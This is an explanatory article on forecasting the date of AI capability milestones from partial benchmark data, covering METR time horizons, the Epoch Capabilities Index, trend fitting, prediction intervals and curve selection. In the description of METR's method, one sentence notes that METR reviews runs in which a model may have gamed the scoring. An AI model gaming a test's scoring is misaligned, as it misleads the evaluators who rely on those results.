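# Forecasting the year of an AI capability milestone from partial benchmark data

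## What is forecast, and from what data

Forecasting the year of an AI capability milestone means estimating when an AI system will first reach a level of ability specified in advance. The evidence is mostly test scores. Researchers test new AI models on sets of tasks as companies release them, which produces a series of scores over time that a forecaster can extend. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI both publish such series. METR measures how long a task AI models can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

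*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. A forecaster with these figures on 1 October 2026 might try to forecast the chance that the best model reaches 170 by 31 December and, if none does by then, when one will.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The *frontier* is the best score that any model has reached by a given date, and a *record* is a score higher than every earlier score on the same benchmark. The *milestone* is a capability level that the forecaster states in advance, usually as a threshold on a benchmark. Here it is 170 points on an index. The *crossing date* is the first date on which the frontier reaches that threshold. *Resolution* is the rule and source used to decide the outcome, for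 instance "the highest ECI on Epoch AI's public page at noon on 31 December".

The forecaster has only *partial data*, meaning scores for part of the year or series that the forecast covers. Sometimes the missing scores do not exist yet, as on 1 October, when the year has three months left. New models can quickly change the ranking. When Hong (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the two models in the title topped the ECI, and neither was among the leaders that Lee had listed.

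A series can also stop far below the target, however many full years it covers. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. Forecasting the date for a month-long task, about 170 working hours, therefore meant extending the curve across a tenfold gap with no reliable data. A forecast for a distant target like this depends almost entirely on whether the trend keeps its shape, whereas a forecast for the rest of a part-finished year depends mainly on which models come out in the remaining weeks.

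### Why "what score by year-end?" and "what year for this score?" are one question

Write M(t) for the highest score among all models that count by date t. This is the running maximum, which is to say the frontier. Write c for the threshold and T for the crossing date. Then

P(T ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ c).

The chance that the crossing happens by date t equals the chance that the frontier M(t) is at or above the threshold c on that date. If the crossing happened by t, some model had reached c by then, and M(t) is still at least c because a running maximum never falls. Conversely, if M(t) is at least c, some model must have reached c by t. The identity therefore holds under any theory of how AI progresses, and the hard part is getting a believable distribution for M(t).

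The same simulation can forecast both the score at a given date and the date a given score is reached. Suppose a computer simulates 1,000 possible futures for the frontier from 1 October onward. In each one, the frontier jumps at every new record and stays flat in between, so it never falls. If the frontier stands at 170 or higher on 31 December in 400 of these futures, the chance of a score of at least 170 at year-end is 40%. Those are also the 400 futures in which the frontier first reaches 170 or higher by 31 December, so the chance that the milestone date falls by year-end is 40% too.

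A forecaster can also use the staircases to answer the last part of the question, "if not then, when?". If 700 of the 1,000 have reached 170 by 31 March, then 300 of the 600 that missed the year-end crossed in the following three months. A forecaster who sees the year close without a crossing should therefore put the chance for the next quarter at 50%, if nothing else has changed. Something else usually has, because the months without a crossing are also evidence about the pace of progress. The median gives the same crossing date in both readings, because the date by which half of the staircases have crossed is the date on which the median frontier reaches 170. The average does not, because the average crossing date has no finite value if progress stalls for good below 170 in even a few futures.

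The identity holds for the best score so far, but not for the newest model's score, because a company may release a small, cheap model in December that scores below October's best. It also requires that recorded scores stay fixed, and in practice they sometimes change. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated its results, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A model at 10 hours could thus drop to 8 and no longer meet a 9-hour threshold. ECI values also change, usually by less, because Epoch AI fits all its data jointly and new results for one model can affect another's value. A forecaster who takes the frontier from a live page needs to specify which day's reading counts.

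### Percentage scores

The simplest series to forecast is the share of a benchmark's tasks that each model gets right. This share depends on the test as much as on the model, so the date when a model will reach 80%, for example, differs between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is far harder.

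Percentage scores are also bounded at both ends. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100% (Ho, Denain and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Between these limits, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, so a five-point gain may take a much larger rise in ability near the top than near the middle. A straight line fitted to rising scores will eventually pass 100%. The period of useful data is also short. Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning top models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them.

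### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability in human working time instead of as a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success.

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task, though for some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and reviews runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring. Last comes a logistic curve that predicts the model's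 chance of success from the length of the task. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at the shorter length where p equals 0.8.

The 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In the formula, these figures imply a β of about 0.8 and roughly a one-in-four chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours. Because the curve falls slowly, a model begins to succeed at long tasks some time before it becomes reliable at short ones.

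The 50% success rate behind a time horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works; models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times are for capable newcomers. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, with none of the background an established employee would have.

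The curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a relation that could bend to match the data. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and look identical on METR's chart. Part of a fast rise through the minutes may come from this flat stretch, and projecting that rise into the hours would then give dates that are too early.

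### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI borrows its method from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. The method, item response theory, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, measured by its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. As an example, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles.

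| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Because benchmarks have models in common, the fit can link models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted the original version by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian estimation, which yields a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The fit does not use release dates, so the method did not build in the steady rise of the frontier over time.

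ECI points have no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the logistic formula and nobody has measured it independently. An ECI value can be converted into expected scores on particular benchmarks, as in the table, or into time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues checked this link by fitting a line from ECI to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and predicting the rest. The correlation was high (R² = 0.85).

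Ho and colleagues concede that a single number also hides specialisation. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and overestimated the scores of several Claude models on GeoBench, which involves images.

### What a date forecast must fix in advance

Loose definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same definition shifted answers by 10 to 15 years. A benchmark threshold removes most of that vagueness, but a forecaster still has to settle several details before the question has one answer.

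A forecast threshold needs an exact scale. "A two-hour time horizon" is incomplete without a success rate, because GPT-5's horizon was over two hours at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The previous record-holder also depends on the success rate. According to tdo, it was Grok 4 at 50%, and o3 and Claude Opus 4 jointly at 80%. Similarly, a threshold of 170 needs the name of the index, because GPT-6 Astra reached 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index when its general ECI was 166. Measurement error matters too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4, so a question about eight hours should specify whether the central estimate decides the outcome.

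The version of the test matters just as much. In September 2026, TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis through three versions of its index in about a week. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the version in use when Astra came out. Four days later, on a version that added new tests and dropped a saturated one, the lead was 57 to 55. Three days after that, on the third version, the two models tied at 53. The new versions changed the answer to "Has any model scored 60?" from yes to no, even though the models were the same.

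METR's measure has changed versions too. For the January 2026 version, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so the choice of version also affects how much history a forecaster has. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure again in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Anyone with an open forecasting question on the older version needs a rule for handling the change.

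A forecast also depends on which models count, especially whether unreleased ones do. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the figures differed because it had included new models that Anthropic had not yet launched. A private model can be the most capable one for months while the best public model stays the same. A company's internal scores may also use a different scale. Anthropic runs its own variant of the ECI with many private benchmarks, and that variant's values are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the short reference page *Epoch AI*.

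Finally, a forecaster must choose whether to date the crossing by the model's release or by the publication of its score. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and skips some models. When Metavert checked METR's results page on 6 October 2026, the page's last logged update was from 8 May, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as unmeasured. If a model comes out on 20 December 2026 and its score crosses the threshold, but the score is only published in January, the crossing falls in 2027 by publication date. The release-date rule puts it in 2026, but nobody can resolve the question until the score comes out in January. That rule also makes the starting point uncertain, because a forecaster using it on 1 October had to estimate where METR's frontier already stood before estimating where it would go.

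## Turning a trend into a range of dates

Once a forecaster has chosen the threshold and the rule for which models count, the simplest way to get a date is to fit a straight line to past records and find where it reaches the threshold. To get a range instead of a single day, the forecaster adds a *prediction interval*, a band around the line that should contain a future score with a stated probability, and finds the dates when the edges of the band reach the threshold.

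### Choosing a scale

A straight line only works on a scale where progress has been roughly steady. Time horizons grow by multiplication. If they double at regular intervals, the raw numbers curve upward, but their logarithms rise in a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore uses the natural logarithm of the time horizon, which rises by about 0.69 with each doubling.

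Percentage scores need a different transformation, the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit has no upper or lower limit, so a line fitted to it never predicts a score above 100%. It also stretches the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. Under the ECI formula, the logit of a model's score is α_b(C_m − D_b), so if capability C rises steadily over time, the logit on any one benchmark rises in a straight line, at α_b times the speed. At 14 ECI points a year, for example, the best models would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues warn that this relationship can fail for specialised models, in which case extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

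If a benchmark has a guessing floor or a faulty answer key, the forecaster also adjusts each score before taking the logit, subtracting the floor and dividing by the distance from floor to ceiling. A score of 70% on a test that runs from 25% to 95% becomes 64%. The logit still magnifies noise in scores close to either limit. On a 100-question test, going from 98 to 99 correct answers changes the logit about as much as going from 50 to 67. Epoch AI avoids such noise in its single-subject indices by requiring a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the subject's benchmarks.

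ECI points need no transformation, since the index already uses the logistic scale. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the equal spacing of the points is only a modelling assumption. This matters less for dates than for claims about how much better one model is than another, because stretching the scale unevenly does not change which model first passes the threshold, or when. It does change which curve looks straight, and therefore where an extrapolation ends up, so the forecaster is relying on the trend having been straight on this particular scale.

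### Fitting the line

Forecasters usually fit the trend to models that set a record when they came out, because the forecast is about the frontier and most new models are cheaper or smaller than the best one. The line is y = a + bt, where t is time, b is the yearly gain and a is the line's height at the starting date. Least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line.

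Besides record-setters, Epoch AI tried three other options in its April 2026 report: the numbered flagship releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily score that rises smoothly from one record to the next. The last option keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The report's main conclusions held with all four.

Epoch AI published a fit of this kind with ECI data from 1 September 2026. It fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and another to non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. The reasoning line rests on these 13 models:

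| Model | Release date | ECI | Distance from the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | −1.0 |
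| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | +0.5 |

The line starts at 137.30 on 12 September 2024 and rises by 14.18 points a year. The models scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, or roughly a month of progress.

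A line drawn between two record scores can have a very different slope from one fitted to all 13 models, because each model has more influence on it. From GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the frontier gained 12.2 points in eight months, or 18 points a year. That slope is too steep because GPT-5 Pro lies further below the fitted line than any other model in the table.

### From a line to a date

The line reaches a threshold c when a + bt = c. Solving for t gives the crossing date:

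t* = (c − a) / b.

For a threshold of 170, t* = (170 − 137.30) / 14.18 = 2.31 years after 12 September 2024, which is about 2 January 2027.

Errors in the line's height shift this date in proportion. At a slope of 14 points a year, each point the line sits too high makes the date 26 days too early, and each point too low makes it 26 days too late. Errors in the slope have an uneven effect because b is in the denominator. Suppose the threshold is 28 points away and the slope is 14 points a year, give or take 4. The central estimate is two years, but the wait is 1.6 years at 18 points a year and 2.8 years at 10, so the date could move about five months earlier or almost ten months later.

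The late side gets longer as uncertainty about the slope grows. A slope of 7 would double the wait to four years, and a slope of 1 would make it 28 years. If the range of plausible slopes includes zero, the range of dates has no upper limit. A forecast that depends mostly on an uncertain slope should therefore have a long late tail, and a forecaster who writes "2028, plus or minus one year" has probably made the late side too short.

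The effect appears with real numbers too. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, which extends slightly further on the fast side. They projected a gain of 1.65 units over three years. That gain would arrive about six and a half months early at the fast end of the interval and eight months late at the slow end, so the range of dates extends further on the late side.

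### The band around the line

Textbooks give the prediction interval for a new point at time t as

a + bt ± q · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / S).

Here s is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line, n is the number of models, t̄ is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from t̄. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in estimating s from few points. For a 90% interval with 13 models, q is 1.80.

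The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new model, which will land above or below the line like the earlier ones. The 1/n covers error in the line's height, and the last term covers error in its slope, which grows with distance from the data. For the ECI fit, these terms are 1, 0.08 and 0.51 on 1 January 2027, so scatter is the largest source of error at that date. The slope term becomes larger than the scatter term in about July 2027 and stays larger for every later date.

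For 1 January 2027, the formula gives a band of 2.6 points on either side of the line. It assumes that the 13 scores are exact, but they are not. Claude Fable 5's ECI of 162.48 has a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76, a width equal to more than five months of progress.

Epoch AI builds its published band in a way that takes this into account. It starts from 500 bootstrap samples, which are 500 alternative versions of the index that show how the scores could have come out with somewhat different benchmark data. In each version it fits a new frontier line and measures the scatter around it. That gives every version its own bell-shaped forecast for a model released on a given date. Averaging the 500 forecasts gives the distribution

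F(ECI | t) = (1/500) · Σ F_ν((ECI − a_d − b_d t) / s_d),

where d numbers the versions, a_d, b_d and s_d are the intercept, slope and scatter in version d, and F_ν is the Student-t distribution with the matching number of degrees of freedom. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this mixture.

| Date | Lower edge | Line | Upper edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June 2026 (last model in the fit) | 158.91 | 161.95 | 166.90 |
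| 20 August 2026 | 161.49 | 164.75 | 170.19 |
| 1 October 2026 | 162.99 | 166.38 | 172.12 |
| 1 January 2027 | 166.23 | 169.95 | 176.37 |

A forecaster can get a range of dates from the band by drawing a horizontal line at 170 and noting where it crosses the central line and each edge. The upper edge passes 170 around 16 August 2026 and the central line around 2 January 2027. The published lower edge stops at 166.23 on 1 January 2027. It was rising by about a quarter of a point a week then, so it would reach 170 about 15 weeks later, around the middle of April 2027.

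The range covers eight months. The textbook formula gives a range of four and a half months, from late October 2026 to mid-March 2027. Measurement error in the index accounts for most of the difference.

The eight-month range is longer on the early side, although an uncertain slope usually stretches the late side. The early edge is four and a half months from the centre and the late edge three and a half. On 1 January 2027 the band extends 6.4 points above the line and 3.7 below it, and over such a short distance this imbalance outweighs the effect of dividing by the slope. The scale probably causes the imbalance. Epoch AI holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at fixed values in every version of the index, so the measured gap between these two models sets the scale for everything above 150. In versions where noise makes that gap small, later models score much higher.

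### Why the band does not give the chance of each crossing date

Epoch AI describes its band as an interval for "the next model on each frontier". It gives the range of scores to expect from a record-setting model if one comes out on date t. Under the band for 16 August 2026, such a model had a 5% chance of scoring 170 or more. The chance that some model had reached 170 by that date differs from this 5% for several reasons, so the eight months can't be read directly as a 90% interval for the crossing date T.

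The frontier, meaning the highest score so far, can reach a milestone only when a new model is released, but the trend line rises continuously. The 13 records came 16 to 104 days apart, with an average gap of 53 days. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July 2026 with a score of 161.06 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July with 161.59, and neither beat Claude Fable 5. By 1 September the line had reached 165.2, while the frontier was still at 162.5. Over the whole period of the fit, the latest record was 32 days old on average, so dates read from the line are too early, by about a month if scatter plays no part.

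Scatter works in the opposite direction, because several models may each get a chance to cross. If two strong models come out at the end of December 2026 and each has a 50% chance of reaching 170, the chance that at least one does so is 75% when their errors are independent. If both depend entirely on the same uncertain slope, the chance is 50%, since either both reach 170 or neither does. The actual chance lies between 50% and 75%, because each model has its own scatter but all models share the slope and the errors in the scale.

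The band also doesn't reflect results already observed. No model had reached 170 by 1 September 2026, which ruled out every earlier crossing date, but the upper edge had passed 170 two weeks before. On 3 September the lower edge was 161.99, which was also impossible because the record was already 162.48 and a record cannot fall.

A forecaster who wants a real distribution for T can simulate it from the same inputs. Each run picks one of the 500 lines, draws release dates for future models, gives each model a score from the line plus its own scatter, and records the date of the first score at or above 170. The forecaster discards runs in which a model reaches 170 before today, since they contradict the record, and reads the rest like the 1,000 simulated futures in the previous section. Release dates are the hardest input to estimate, and forecasts for the end of a year are particularly sensitive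 to them.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives a partial method for turning a trend into a range of dates. It rebuilds the index with four separate skills and places groups of people on the same scales. The fit produces many plausible sets of abilities. For each set, the analysis finds the record-setting models, measures how fast the record rose over an 18-month window, and extends the record at that speed until it reaches the level of a human group. Each set gives one crossing date, and together these dates form a distribution. In abstract reasoning, the median date for AI reaching the level of a domain expert is spring 2027, and the median for reaching the level of top human performers is mid-2028.

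The 95% ranges extend several years further, and much further for the ability to carry out long tasks. Part of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the threshold. A score of 170 is exact, but the level of a domain expert is an estimate, in some cases based on a handful of measurements. In t* = (c − a) / b, an error in c moves the date just as an error in a does. Four of the project's ten fitting runs put the human groups at somewhat different levels, and that alone moved the dates by months to years. The method still assumes that progress continues at its recent speed, and because it extends the record smoothly, it leaves out the gaps between releases.

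### Forecasting with doubling times

If h is the current time horizon, c is the target and d is the doubling time, reaching the target takes log₂(c/h) doublings, so the wait is d × log₂(c/h).

METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at roughly 5 hours in November 2025. Reaching a target of one working month (167 hours) would require a 33.4-fold increase, or about 5.1 doublings. METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes. The third column below instead starts from Globaia's newer figure for METR's horizon, roughly 17 hours in April 2026, which leaves 3.3 doublings.

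| Doubling time | From 5 hours in November 2025 | From 17 hours in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | August 2028 | January 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | February 2027 | February 2027 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first forecast by 18 months. The newer starting point brings the slowest date forward by seven months and barely changes the fastest. The horizon grew from 5 to 17 hours in under five months, which is 1.8 doublings of about 80 days each, so it had kept pace with the fastest of the three trends. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a 17-hour starting point may be well off.

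The five-hour starting point was uncertain too. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. With a doubling every 131 days, starting from the top of that interval gives a working month in April 2027, and starting from the bottom gives January 2028. A fitted line is a better starting point than the latest measurement because it averages out measurement errors for individual models, but it cannot remove an error that all recent models share. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates were twice the true times, the horizons of models in that range would be too high by up to one doubling, and a forecast at 131 days per doubling would be up to 131 days too early.

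The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's earlier set of 170 tasks and 131 days on the January 2026 set of 228. Most of the models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Over 5.1 doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the working-month date forward by almost six months.

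Converting an ECI forecast into a time horizon makes this kind of uncertainty easy to see, because a modest error on a logarithmic scale is a large error in hours. Ho and colleagues converted their projection for October 2028 into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a more than tenfold range.

### What the published intervals leave out

Both organisations publish intervals with their trends. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. That interval and the ECI band each cover only some of the possible errors, so neither shows the full uncertainty in the date.

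| Source of error | ECI band | Interval on METR's doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error in the scores | Included, through the 500 versions of the index | Included, by redrawing task families, tasks and runs |
| Scatter of the next model around the line | Included | Left out, because the interval describes the rate of progress and not the next model |
| Error in the slope from having few models | Left out | Left out |
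| Choice of curve and starting date | Left out | Left out |

The ECI band leaves out slope error because Epoch AI divides the distance from the line by s_d alone, whereas the textbook formula would multiply s_d by the square root given above. The slopes do vary across the 500 versions, but only because the scores vary. Every version uses the same models, so the band doesn't reflect how the line might have differed if companies had released different ones. Including this error would probably widen the interval by less than a tenth on 1 January 2027, when measurement error dominates, but it would matter more for later dates.

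The ranges leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of curve and starting date. METR's alternative doubling times of 89 and 196 days both fall outside its interval of 107 to 161, so the choice of where the trend begins moves the date more than everything the interval includes. The ECI band likewise assumes that the line from September 2024 onward is the right one to extend, but an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change of pace in April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterwards. A forecaster can try several curves and compare how well each predicted scores not used to fit it, as the next section describes.

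The index can also change after a forecast is made. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, two months after the September fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason. The September range for 170 is based on the old scores, so a current range requires repeating the fit with the new ones.

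## Choosing the curve and detecting a change of pace

The forecast of early January 2027 for 170 ECI points assumes that the best models' scores keep following a straight line. That assumption fails if the true curve bends or if there is a *structural break*, a lasting change in the rate or level of a trend. Past scores give some evidence about both risks, but less than one might think from a smooth chart.

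### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Growth that starts out exponential often ends up S-shaped, because something it depends on runs out. The standard S-curve is the logistic,

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when the curve is halfway up. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to

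y(t) ≈ L e^(−k t₀) · e^(kt).

This is exponential growth, and the ceiling L appears only in the product L e^(−k t₀). A curve with twice the ceiling and a halfway date one doubling time later has the same product, so both curves fit early data equally well.

An S-curve looks much like an exponential until it nears its ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the matching exponential and its growth rate is 5% lower. Suppose time horizons stand at 17 hours, with an early doubling time of 131 days and a ceiling of 100 hours. The horizon is then 17% below the exponential, and the doubling time has lengthened to 158 days. That is still within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, so the data could not rule this ceiling out. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, the horizon would be only 0.2% below the exponential. The two curves are hard to tell apart today, but with the 100-hour ceiling no model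 ever reaches a working month of 167 hours, while with the 10,000-hour ceiling a model does so in mid-2027.

Percentage scores avoid most of this problem because the forecaster knows roughly where they must stop. Time horizons and ECI points have no known ceiling, so anyone who expects a plateau needs outside evidence, such as limits on money, computing power or data. That evidence can mislead. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster ECI trend began in early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining (the first stage of training, on a very large amount of text) was hitting a wall.

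### Exponential growth or something faster

METR extrapolates time horizons with an exponential, and a straight line in raw minutes fits its measurements poorly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. A straight line through GPT-4 and o1 rises by 1.7 minutes a month. It gives GPT-3.5, released a year before GPT-4, a horizon of minus 17 minutes, and it predicts about an hour for February 2026. An exponential through the same two models gives GPT-3.5 about one minute (Lee's figure is 30 seconds) and predicts about three hours for February 2026. That is still two doublings short of Claude Opus 4.6, compared with three and a half for the straight line.

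A logistic curve would add a ceiling that forecasters cannot estimate from the data. A hyperbolic curve, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), implies that the time horizon becomes infinite at the date t₀, and the fitted date can move a lot when one recent score changes. An exponential has only two parameters and assumes neither a ceiling nor a date when the time horizon becomes infinite.

Some forecasters still expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Todd gives the usual argument: a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. If so, each doubling would need less new skill than the last. A reader of Todd's essay objected that junior developers who can finish a multiweek feature cannot necessarily plan and guide a project of a million lines of code. The disagreement is about whether longer tasks need more of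 the same skills or different ones, and the existing data cannot settle it because few of METR's tasks are that long.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 131 days, all the doublings together take 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite after about three and a half years. The change matters little over the first few doublings. Going from 17 hours to a working month takes 384 days instead of 432, but going from 17 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 675 days instead of 901.

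AI could also make growth faster than exponential by speeding up AI research. In spring 2026 Todd doubted that this had begun. Anthropic's researchers had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Because research also needs computing power, a gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was much higher.

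### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence about the future. Epoch AI's April 2026 report instead scored each curve on data that it had not yet seen. It compared eight:

| Curve | Formula | How the pace behaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each group, reasoning and non-reasoning models |
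| Piecewise linear | A line that may bend once | Constant, or changes on one date |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises to infinity at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Because the time horizon was already on a log scale, an "exponential" fit to it in the table means doubly exponential growth in hours.

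Epoch AI compared the curves with an *expanding-window test*. It fitted every curve to the four or five earliest data points and measured how far each one missed the later scores. It then added one data point and repeated this until the data ran out. The ECI test began with data up to June 2024 and the time-horizon test with data up to January 2024. Epoch AI measured error as the root mean square, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. It computed this error for the next release and for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, and used the six-month error as its main measure.

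The 13 reasoning-model records from the previous section illustrate one step of such a test. A line fitted to the nine records up to GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025, predicts the next record, GPT-5.3 Codex, almost exactly, but its predictions for the following three are too low by 1.3, 2.7 and 1.8 points. The root mean square error across all four is 1.8 points, or about six weeks of progress.

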